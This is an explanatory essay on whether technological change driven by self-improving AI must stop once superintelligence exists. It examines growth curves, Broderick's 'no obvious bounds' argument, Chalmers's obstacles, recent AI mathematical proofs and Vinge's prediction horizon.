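# Must Runaway Technological Change Stop Once Superintelligence Exists?

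## What it would mean for change to stop

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology improves so fast, largely through its own products, that people can no longer follow or foresee what comes next. Most versions of the idea begin with a machine far more intelligent than any person. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and each round may take less time than the last. Several writers who take this idea seriously see nothing that would obviously stop the process. Their critics reply that it must stop at some point, because growth always does. Both sides could be right, because people in this debate use "stop" in at least three senses and "must" in three others.

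### Where the question comes from

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) memoir of his late friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with the mathematician about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as they knew them could not continue.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

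The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann had probably meant ordinary progress, but he considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A few years later the Australian writer Damien Broderick called the same prospect "the Spike", after the near-vertical line that change would trace on a graph, and saw no obvious barrier that would flatten it.

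Most people now use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Good called this an "ultraintelligent machine", and some older texts call it "hyperintelligence". Runaway change is technological change that speeds itself up because each advance makes the next one larger or brings it sooner. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of such loops, uses the term very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and even cases where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is one possible result of the loop. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines it as a rapid increase in intelligence to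 superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones.

So the loop can run without an explosion. Even if machine intelligence does explode, other technology need not advance at the same pace. This matters because the claim that change is unstoppable usually covers medicine, energy and factories as well as software.

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI company OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers, written by a model it had not yet released, on more than 370 open problems. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), Jack Clark, a cofounder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes AI as beginning to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously, and places the world in the singularity's "early stages". But the experts in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) still put superintelligent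 AI in the future, perhaps as soon as 2027. Any claim about what happens after superintelligence therefore depends on systems that no company has made public or that nobody has built.

### Four ways to grow

Suppose a single number could express how advanced technology is, and that it equals 1 today. (No such number exists, which causes problems later.) Here are four courses it could take.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Hyperbolic |
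|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 84 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 91 | 100 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 98 | no value |

The linear course adds 1 every year, while the exponential course doubles every year. The logistic course also nearly doubles every year at first, but its growth slows as it nears the ceiling, producing the S-curve seen in populations that run out of food.

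On the hyperbolic course, the value is 10 divided by the number of years left until year 10. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single decade. The value grows slowly at first and doesn't catch up with the straight line until year 9. It then passes 1,000 less than four days before year 10 and a million about five minutes before. At year 10 the formula has no value, which is what mathematicians call a singularity. Growth equations with this feature often appear in models of self-improving AI.

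In year 2 the exponential is at 4 and the logistic at 3.9. In year 3 they are at 8 and 7.5. Someone living through those years with slightly noisy measurements could not tell which curve the world was following, or therefore whether there was a ceiling. Ord similarly argues that exponential growth in general is often a good model of how a process starts, and that people find out only later that they were looking at the bottom of an S-curve.

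The table also helps distinguish three quantities that people usually lump together as "progress." The level of technology is the number in the table, the rate of change is how much that number rises in a year, and acceleration is how much the yearly rise is growing. For a car, these would be distance covered, speed, and how fast the speed is increasing. On the linear course, the level rises forever, the rate stays at 1 a year, and the acceleration is zero. On the logistic course, the rate peaks at about 17 points in the seventh year, then falls to roughly 16, 12, 7 and 4 in the following years.

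One complication is that people state rates both in absolute terms and as percentages. The exponential course gains more each year than the year before, so it accelerates without end in absolute terms, but its percentage growth stays at 100 percent a year. An economist could call this growth steady while an engineer called it explosive, without either being wrong.

The other complication is the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Ord points out that an Elo score is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating a given opponent. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially, so whether chess AI is accelerating depends on the scale. The choice of scale usually doesn't affect whether progress is endless, because if a quantity rises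 without limit, so does its logarithm. But there are exceptions. A machine's average time between mistakes could rise without limit, for example, while its reliability, in percent, can't exceed 100.

### What "stop" can mean

In the weakest sense, technological change stops when it no longer accelerates. In a stronger sense, it stops when its rate falls to nearly zero and the level of technology plateaus. In a third sense, it stops because someone decides to end it or because a disaster ends it.

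Acceleration can end without change coming anywhere near a stop. Suppose a society's technology took a century to gain its last 100 points on some index. After machines arrive, the pace rises every year until it settles permanently at 100 points a year. Acceleration has then ended, but each year brings as much change as that whole century did, and hardly anyone living there would say that change had stopped.

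Ord makes this more precise by asking which quantity the limit applies to. A cap on the level of technology flattens the curve, a cap on the yearly gain leaves a rising straight line, and a cap on the percentage growth rate leaves an exponential. Ord thinks a cap on growth rates is quite likely, since each turn of the self-improvement loop probably needs some minimum time. He finds it plausible that technology would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research, then at a rising rate as AI takes over the work, then at a steady exponential rate at machine speed, and only then plateau. In the third stage, the growth rate has stopped rising, but technology gains more each year than ever before.

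Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed. Anything that depends on material resources can eventually grow no faster than that. Between time 10 and time 11, a cube grows from 1,000 to 1,331, a gain of 331, or about 33 percent. Between time 100 and time 101, it gains 30,301, which is only 3 percent. Percentage growth falls toward zero even as the yearly gain keeps increasing. Measured by percentage growth, change in such a world would nearly have stopped, but it would be wrong to call that a stop when people were still building on new stars and adding more each year than the year before.

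The second sense requires a reason for the rate itself to fade. Sandberg suggests that the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, and that new ones get harder to find as the known ones accumulate. Knowledge would then follow a logistic curve, approaching the limit of the knowable without ever reaching it, which is why "nearly nothing" is the right phrase for a plateau. Sandberg adds that other things of value might keep growing after knowledge levels off. Some writers use "singularity" for the midpoint of this S-curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration. In that usage, announcing that the singularity has arrived means forecasting a slowdown, though half of the total growth is still to come.

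Technological change could also level off without superintelligence ever arriving. Vinge considered the possibility that machines would never learn to do the design work that better hardware needs. Hardware would then level off, and people would enjoy "a golden age" that was also "an end of progress". He compared this to the biologist Gunther Stent's forecast that progress would run out, though Stent acknowledged that the development of transhuman intelligence would break his projections. This may well happen, but it is not evidence about what superintelligence would do.

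The third sense is different in kind, because a halt by decision or disaster could come at any point on any of the curves, however much was left to discover. Ord mentions several restrictions that lawmakers or companies might put on recursive self-improvement, including monthly speed limits on capability and enforced pauses at set levels. A speed limit that held would end the acceleration but let change continue, while a pause would stop change for as long as it lasted. Vinge doubted that any prohibition could hold, because anyone who gave up an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. Even that might not end technological change if capable machines survived to continue it.

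### How strong a "must"?

People who say that runaway change must stop may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that physics forbids endless change. This would be true even if change continued for another billion years before reaching a limit. The claim is probably right for anything made of matter and energy. Sandberg thinks it less obvious that knowledge or culture has an upper limit, because the known physical limits allow a very large, though finite, amount of information to be stored.

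Another claim is that change must end soon after superintelligence appears. This is much stronger, and no general truth about finite worlds can establish it. It requires a specific obstacle that change would soon reach and that a mind much better than ours could not overcome.

The last is that change will probably end at a level nobody can now name. Here "must" expresses a strong expectation, perhaps the most widely held of the three. Ord reports a general belief that self-improving AI would level off, and lists possible ceilings set by the limits of intelligence itself, the limits of present chips and algorithms, or flaws in the AI that started the process. Some of these ceilings may be enormously far above human ability and others not far above it. If the ceiling depends on the starting system, two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

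Most disputes about the subject mix these claims, usually by treating a point about the first as if it settled the second. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" had led people to assume that the idea involves a mathematical infinity, and to ignore it as unphysical. But he found few writers, if any, who thought infinite progress in finite time plausible, and seventeen years later Ord was not sure that anyone in the field believed in it. Proponents claim that growth could follow a steep curve for a long way before something slows it, and pointing out that the universe is finite doesn't refute that. People also make the opposite mistake of treating their failure to see a nearby obstacle as evidence that there is none far off.

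Saying that change will stop "soon" also leaves open how far technology will advance first. Suppose the ceiling is a million times higher than the level at which superintelligence arrives, or about twenty doublings away. At one doubling a year, technology reaches the ceiling in about twenty years. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, technology reaches it in less than two. Faster acceleration therefore tends to end sooner, and Ord notes that hyperbolic growth will probably break down earlier than exponential growth, though not necessarily at a lower level. So a person who expects change to stop within two years of superintelligence might be predicting either a modest gain or a millionfold improvement.

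## The argument that nothing obvious would stop the change

In the essay *Tearing Toward the Spike* (2001), Damien Broderick wrote of "a cascading multiplier that has no obvious bounds". He was writing for general readers and not building a formal proof, but his case divides fairly cleanly into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence drives technology.
2. A mind that can redesign itself improves the very thing that drives technology.
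3. Any single technique eventually saturates, but a successor takes over from it.
4. Nobody knows of a barrier at the human level of intelligence or just above it.
5. So there is no reason to expect a halt.

The first two premises supply the multiplier, and the next two rule out bounds. Some of the four are much better supported than others, and the conclusion also needs a premise that isn't on the list.

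According to Chalmers, an intelligence explosion needs an ability that amplifies itself, a correlation between that ability and the others people care about, and systems that use it. He calls the corresponding failures structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, and doesn't think anyone has a conclusive argument that rules out any of them.

### Minds as the engine of technology

Much of the historical support for the first premise comes from Daniel Clemmensen, a fellow enthusiast. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) reports his view that technical progress is speeding up largely because the world has more trained scientists and engineers and needs less and less effort to supply the essentials of life. Tools such as the printing press and the computer also make each person more productive.

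This is decent evidence that more thinking produces more technology. It isn't quite evidence that better thinking does, because human brains have hardly changed since the printing press, while the number of people working on technical problems and the equipment they use have changed a lot. Chalmers addresses better thinking more directly by comparing individuals. He suggests that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing also had good timing, since he would have had no electronics to work with if he had been born in 1712.

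Another possible obstacle is a weak correlation between abilities. A machine could keep getting better at programming, and so at building machines that program better still, without getting much better at biology or at ending wars. Chalmers regards the strength of such correlations as an open question, but he answers that the improving ability only has to bring with it the ability to build systems that have the other one. A machine that programmed superbly but couldn't do chemistry might still write a program that could. This answer works best where someone can test how good the new program is. Experiments would do that for chemistry, but it's harder to say how anyone would test for wisdom.

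### Does each mind build a better one?

The second premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it also gets better, in proportion, at designing other intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations, and he offers a hundredfold increase as one possible mark of superintelligence. In his counterexample, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The generations can continue forever without the total gain ever exceeding about 21 percent.

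In that second case, each machine is still better than its maker, but there is no intelligence explosion. So knowing that a mind can improve itself tells us little about whether an explosion will follow unless we also know how large the successive gains are. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle. Even so, he expects a 10 percent gain to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. Thorstad (2022) considers this kind of expectation implausible in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers adds that even if the gains shrink, a small rise in intelligence together with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects.

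Chalmers answers the worry that proportionality can't hold indefinitely by assuming it only for a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred, as long as these are enough to reach superintelligence. This makes his argument much easier to defend, but he no longer makes any claim about the generations after that, and Broderick's conclusion is about those later generations.

### How S-curves stack

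In a 1995 talk to computing professionals in San Diego, Vinge conceded that exponential growth within any specific process must saturate, and that it sometimes collapses, as animal populations do when they outgrow their food supply. But he pointed out, as Broderick recounts, that a successful technology is "usually a superposition of saturating curves". When one component technique levels off, another continues the growth.

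Electronic switches are a good example. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes. Inside a tube, a hot filament gives off electrons, and a voltage controls their flow. Engineers made tubes smaller and more reliable, but the filament always used power and eventually burned out, so machines with more tubes failed more often. The transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs first built in 1947, controls the current inside a solid crystal and needs no filament. Early transistors were expensive and in some respects worse than tubes, and for years both were in use. But transistors had far more room to improve, and once they overtook tubes, the limits of tubes no longer mattered to computer makers. Putting many transistors on one chip then began another curve of improvement.

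To see how such curves add up, suppose each new technique has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one's, and reaches half of that ceiling ten years after the previous one reached half of its own.

| Year | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All four | With a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 12 | 1.5 | 74 | 74 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 122 | 731 | 746 |
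| 40 | 10 | 100 | 988 | 5,000 | 6,098 | 7,317 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,878 | 10,988 | 60,988 |
| 60 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,998 | 11,108 | 109,889 |

Between years 20 and 30 the total grows about tenfold, even though the first technique has stopped improving and the second nearly has. If new techniques kept arriving on schedule, the total would keep growing tenfold every decade. If the fourth technique is the last, the total will level off a little above 11,000. In year 30 the totals in these two cases differ by only 2 percent, so the total is no better a guide to when growth will end than the early part of a single S-curve. Laboratory research would be a better guide, because a fifth technique, if there is one, would already exist there in some weak form.

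Nothing in the mathematics guarantees a next curve, and Broderick knew it. He thought competition would make chip companies fund research in many directions at once, so that one of them would surely come up with a successor, "assuming there is one and they can find it". Physics determines whether a successor exists, but finding it also depends on who is looking, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at looking. The second premise therefore gives some support to the part of the third premise that concerns finding a successor.

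Broderick also wondered whether the smooth exponential was partly an artifact, since it is the simplest curve to try after a straight line. As a check, he used the record for the largest known prime number, which had 378,632 digits in September 1996 and more than two million in June 1999. A method devised by Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer, gave a nearly 80 percent chance that someone would find a prime of three million digits by November 2001. Someone did find one that month, with about four million digits. But the next tenfold increase, to 41 million digits, took until October 2024. A new project that pooled volunteers' computers had driven much of the earlier surge, and later advances kept raising the record, but much more slowly.

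Stacking also leaves open how steep the total becomes. Broderick expected an asymptote in the rate of change, meaning a line that the curve approaches ever more closely. His image of a spike suggests a vertical one, with the rate heading toward infinity at some date. Vinge has remarked that he sees no necessary vertical asymptotes, which is the safer position. In the table, the total could rise tenfold a decade for as long as successors kept arriving and still never become vertical. To become vertical, it would need successors to arrive at ever shorter intervals or with ever larger jumps, and either would need its own justification.

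Clemmensen denied that there would be a true mathematical singularity but thought progress would become so fast that the difference wouldn't matter. Broderick's book quotes his prediction, the most excited in the book, that before long "everything that can be known, will be known" and that anything the laws of physics permit would be achievable. If that happened, technological change would end because nothing would be left to achieve.

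### A stall at the human level

Broderick himself considered several futures with no Spike. In one, AI reaches human-level intelligence and stalls. Natural selection gives this idea some support. It has been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years, and if much greater intelligence were within easy reach, one might expect some animal to have it by now.

The obvious reply is that natural selection is a poor guide to what designers can do. Broderick contrasts its "clumsy bumbling" with the foresight of people, who can simulate a change before making it and so improve designs thousands of times faster. Selection was also limited to human brains that could run on about 20 watts, fit through a birth canal and grow from a single cell, and none of these constraints applies to a data center.

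Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach, or come close to, the upper limit of possible intelligence. A process that improves by small steps can get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes things worse. But designers can also spot a promising design that is very different from the current one and move straight to it. He allows that some kinds of mind might still be out of reach, but thinks that small steps and large jumps together would lead far beyond ordinary human ability.

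The Spike would also be avoided if human-level AI never arrived. Broderick considered the physicist Roger Penrose the most notable defender of this view. Penrose thought that true intelligence depends on physics that nobody yet understands, which lets neurons do things no ordinary computer can. Vinge replied that if this ability is physical, engineers can learn to reproduce it, perhaps some decades later. He then asked what people, or the machine itself, would build five months after that.

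For a long time, people had little more than general considerations like these for judging the fourth premise. AI systems have since provided direct evidence on part of it by solving mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, the first time that AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Much bigger results followed in the autumn.

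OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an internal system that resolved a question about the standard equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The system proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can develop unlimited speeds in a finite time. The successful group had about 10,000 agents (copies of the model working in parallel) and took about 88 hours. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, took another 17 hours. People helped by moving agents over from other problems after an early success on a related question, and by using another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

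The case doesn't clearly show whether the system solved the problem by thinking better than mathematicians or only by thinking more. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person. Specialists have probably spent more time than that on the problem since the 1930s. But the agents also produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a person writing a thousand words an hour would need nearly 50,000 working years to match that. The distinction hardly matters for Broderick's premise, since either better thinking or more of it takes machines past what people had managed.

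The October release of hundreds of papers is less open to this doubt, because each result took little computing. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. It made progress on 372 of them, solving 63 percent of those completely and special cases of another 27 percent. The results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) include a faster way to multiply matrices. Human mathematicians had failed to solve any of the 4,000 problems, so the model's failure rate of about 90 percent need not be a sign of a ceiling. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle in every direction.

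The most famous of the proofs shows that an expert and a machine together can go beyond what experts had achieved without one, but it is weaker evidence about what machines can do alone. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a comparison between those months of expert-guided work and OpenAI's October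 results, most of which came from a single prompt. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space matching the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem.

A ceiling exactly at the human level now looks very unlikely, at least in mathematics. The proofs do not show how far above that level a ceiling might be, and they have no bearing on the other three premises. It is unclear whether a system that can prove the Kakeya conjecture could design a better system, and even less clear that it could do so a hundred times in a row.

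### The missing premise

Even if all four premises are true, change could still stop because nobody continues it. Chalmers considers such manifestation obstacles the most serious of the three kinds. Some come from circumstances, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of resources. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run down because they exhaust their energy or some other resource. But he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines, and he expects the machines to find new ones.

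Chalmers thinks motivational obstacles are more likely. People might prevent further development. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them unwilling or because they concluded that building them wasn't in their interest. One reply is that a single machine with a strong desire to create something better would be enough to keep the change going. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if such a machine comes first, but existing machines might be able to block one that comes later.

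Broderick's argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that someone able to continue the change will want to and that nothing will prevent them. The phrase "no obvious bounds" doesn't establish this, because wars, laws and changes of mind are obvious things that could stop the change. People disagree only about how likely they are to do so.

### How much "no obvious barrier" proves

Failing to see a barrier is evidence that none exists only to the extent that someone would have seen it if it were there. A driver in fog who sees no wall in the next 20 meters can be fairly sure there isn't one there, but has learned nothing about the road a kilometer ahead.

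Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a barrier lies within some range, and let *d* be the chance that people would have noticed it if it did. If they notice nothing, the probability falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*), by Bayes' theorem. If *p* is 50 percent, the probability falls to about 9 percent when *d* is 90 percent, but only to about 47 percent when *d* is 10 percent.

The chance of noticing a barrier near the human level is now reasonably good, because researchers have studied brains for a long time and have built machines that surpass people at some hard tasks. The chance must be low for barriers far above that level. Engineers often discover barriers by running into them. Around 2000, Intel expected the design behind its Pentium 4 processors to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but heat stopped it below 4. Intel had overestimated the limit despite having every reason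 to look hard for such a problem. Chipmakers then put several processors on one chip, which got around the barrier for tasks that divide into parts but helped much less with those that don't.

Chalmers argues that opponents of an intelligence explosion have to say which obstacle will prevent it, while proponents have to make the case that there are none. Saying that no obstacle is obvious is a fair challenge to opponents, but it doesn't yet make the case that none exists.

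Broderick's premises support the claim that change need not stop at the human level or a little above it. The claim that it will not stop is much stronger, because it covers every later step. Suppose that each time a technique saturates, there is a 95 percent chance that a successor takes over. At every handover, someone could truthfully say there was no particular reason to expect a halt. Yet the chance of getting through ten handovers is only about 60 percent, and through fifty about 8 percent.

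Those figures assume that the risk of failure stays the same. If better minds halved it at every handover, from 5 percent to 2.5 and so on, the chance of never failing would be about 90 percent. If the problems got harder faster than the minds improved, the risk would rise and the run would end sooner. An observer at the first handover who saw no barrier ahead could not tell which of these cases applied.

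## What unpredictability does and does not show

Vinge thought nobody can predict what will happen after superintelligence arrives, however hard they try, and he called the event a singularity partly for that reason. If he was right, no human can work out in advance whether change will stop afterwards. This unpredictability would not be evidence that change will stop or that it will continue.

### Why forecasts might fail

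A prediction horizon is the point in the future beyond which present methods of forecasting fail. Such horizons are ordinary. Weather forecasters, for example, can say little about a particular day three weeks away beyond what is normal for the season. Vinge claimed that the horizon at superintelligence is different in kind. In the Long Now Foundation's retelling of his 1980s stories, innovations that once took years come within months, then days, and then the record stops. Elon University's collection of old predictions quotes him as telling *Wired* magazine in 1995 that things past that point are "completely unknowable".

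Vinge's reason depends on who does the inventing. A person from 1800 couldn't have predicted the transistor but could have learned how one works, because its inventors had the same kind of brain. Vinge accepted that some superhuman minds might be merely faster versions of ours, which he called "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different, and he could describe it only by analogy. He asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. If superintelligence is as different from people as people are from dogs, people won't be able to anticipate its inventions by thinking for longer.

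The wiki entry *Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012) argues that people can't always predict what a superintelligence would do. A person who could would be able to do the same thing in every situation, and so would be a superintelligence too. Since people aren't superintelligences, they can't always predict one. The argument works, but it proves only that people will fail to predict some of the machine's choices, not that they will fail to predict all of them.

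The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a related conclusion in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), with an argument that does not involve superhuman minds. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. But nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. To show that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, later illustrated the point with a Stone Age conversation in which someone who predicts the invention of the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and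 so invents it.

Popper's argument applies to every period, so it gives no reason to think that superintelligence is special. It also applies to the superintelligence itself. A machine that had absorbed everything people know still couldn't list its future discoveries, so it might not know whether it was about to run out of them. However, the argument only covers the content of discoveries. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners couldn't have written down the sequence of human DNA, but they expected to have it within 15 years, and they announced an essentially complete version in 2003.

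### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he organized a discussion of Vinge's version. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen people did, but Good and Minsky did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and the Extropians email list hosted an open debate from 6 to 20 September 1998. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished a version of the discussion in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

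Much of the argument was about what "singularity" meant. Broderick's comment relayed three meanings that Sandberg had distinguished. In a *transcension*, people change into something completely different and unknowable, by enhancing themselves or by moving their minds into computers. An *inflexion point* is where the S-curve of progress begins to slow. The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what happens.

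These meanings have different implications for whether change stops. A transcension requires change to continue at least until people have become unrecognizable. But a horizon only limits what people can foresee, so change could either slow down or accelerate further. Vinge replied that the horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. He had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description must replace it.

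The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea differently, into three claims. *Verticality* is the claim that technological development will become extremely fast, and *superintelligence* is the claim that machines will exceed human intelligence. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people can predict nothing beyond a certain date, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but one could be true and another false. For example, technology could develop extremely fast along a course that somebody had forecast correctly.

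Bostrom considered unpredictability a very strong claim, because it implies that people know little about the world after superintelligence and can't find out more. If they believed this, they would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they couldn't tell which actions would help. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* urges people to prepare now for the many developments such an explosion would bring, which assumes they can foresee at least some of them. The claim could still be true despite these implications, so Bostrom also offered some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents instead of one, he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior.

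Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and had already learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as it always has. Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but a view like Hanson's had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, and that the rest might work like extraordinarily good intuition.

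In the open debate, Finney (1998) discussed a comparison between people and insects. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, including humans, and this works well because some of them would try to catch it. Finney thought that people might similarly get a few simple things right about minds far beyond their own. This seems reasonable, though simple rules can miss some dangers, just as avoiding large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from insecticide.

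By this time Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, had accepted Vinge's milder wording, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and thought they still disagreed mainly about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of further progress could produce a world that is very hard to imagine, but Vinge was suggesting that a few years might be enough. Hanson wanted an analysis that supported this speed, didn't get one, and gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". Vinge, the writer most closely associated with the horizon, bet first on a very sudden takeoff. His second bet was that progress would stall early and there would be no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complicated software.

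### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, was one of the thirteen commentators, and in 1998 he dismissed the question of what life would be like afterwards. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he used an imagined chess game against Garry Kasparov to explain why a greater intelligence can be predictable in one way and unpredictable in another. He can't predict Kasparov's exact moves, because if he could, he would play at least as well as Kasparov. But he can predict that Kasparov will win.

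Suppose a strong club player with an Elo rating of 2000 faces a champion rated 2800. The 800-point gap gives the champion an expected score of about 99 percent, so a spectator can be almost certain of the result. But if the spectator can guess each of the champion's moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion.

But besides the champion's strength, the spectator knows the rules, the opponent's weakness and, most importantly, that the champion wants to win. A champion who wanted to lose, perhaps to encourage a child, could do so just as reliably. To predict what a superintelligence will achieve without predicting how, people would need to know its goals.

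Bostrom had proposed a way to get this knowledge in his 1998 comment. Under his "track hypothesis", the superintelligence's values determine where the world ends up, because its technology would be good enough to give it what it wants. A forecaster would therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when they build it. Each value has an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. Once history is on a track toward one attractor, it stays on that track until it gets there. Bostrom mentioned a possible superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he couldn't think why anyone would build it.

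A superintelligence's values affect when it would stop developing technology, and we can see this without understanding any of its inventions. The park-bench machine would improve its technology for as long as better technology meant more benches. It would then have no use for further research, so technological change would end even though no law of nature forced it to. A machine that valued new discoveries for their own sake would continue until it could find nothing more.

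So the far future could be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom later illustrated the general point in *The Future of Humanity* with the example of a traveler. It may be hard to predict where she will be an hour into her journey but easy to predict that after five hours she will have arrived.

The track hypothesis depends on several assumptions, however. Bostrom assumed that the builders wouldn't make a serious mistake about the machine's values. If they did, the world might still head for an attractor, but nobody could identify it from what the builders wanted. Several machines with different values might also block one another, or compromise on a result that none of them would have chosen alone. Bostrom was confident that a superintelligence wouldn't change its most fundamental values, which is plausible for a machine with one clearly defined goal but less so for one whose values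 are as muddled as a person's. He acknowledged that even someone who knew the winning value might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would serve it best.

### What ignorance supports

A prediction horizon depends on who is predicting. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled discussing the singularity with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything except the name. He intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find it quite clear what was going on. Vinge conceded that his claims about the horizon might be moot if people became smarter along the way. If Moravec had become smarter and Vinge had not, only Moravec could have followed the technological change, but the same change would have continued or halted around both of them. Whether a given person can see what is coming is therefore weak evidence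 about whether change will stop.

Evidence favors one possibility over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. People today would probably find the future no easier to foresee if change halted 30 years after superintelligence appeared than if it continued for a million years, because 30 years of superhuman invention would be enough to baffle them. So the future's unpredictability should not change the relative odds of those two possibilities.

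If change stopped the moment superintelligence appeared, the world might remain fairly predictable, so unpredictability is linked to at least some further change. But people expect the future to be unpredictable largely because they already expect that change, so using the unpredictability as evidence for it would be circular.

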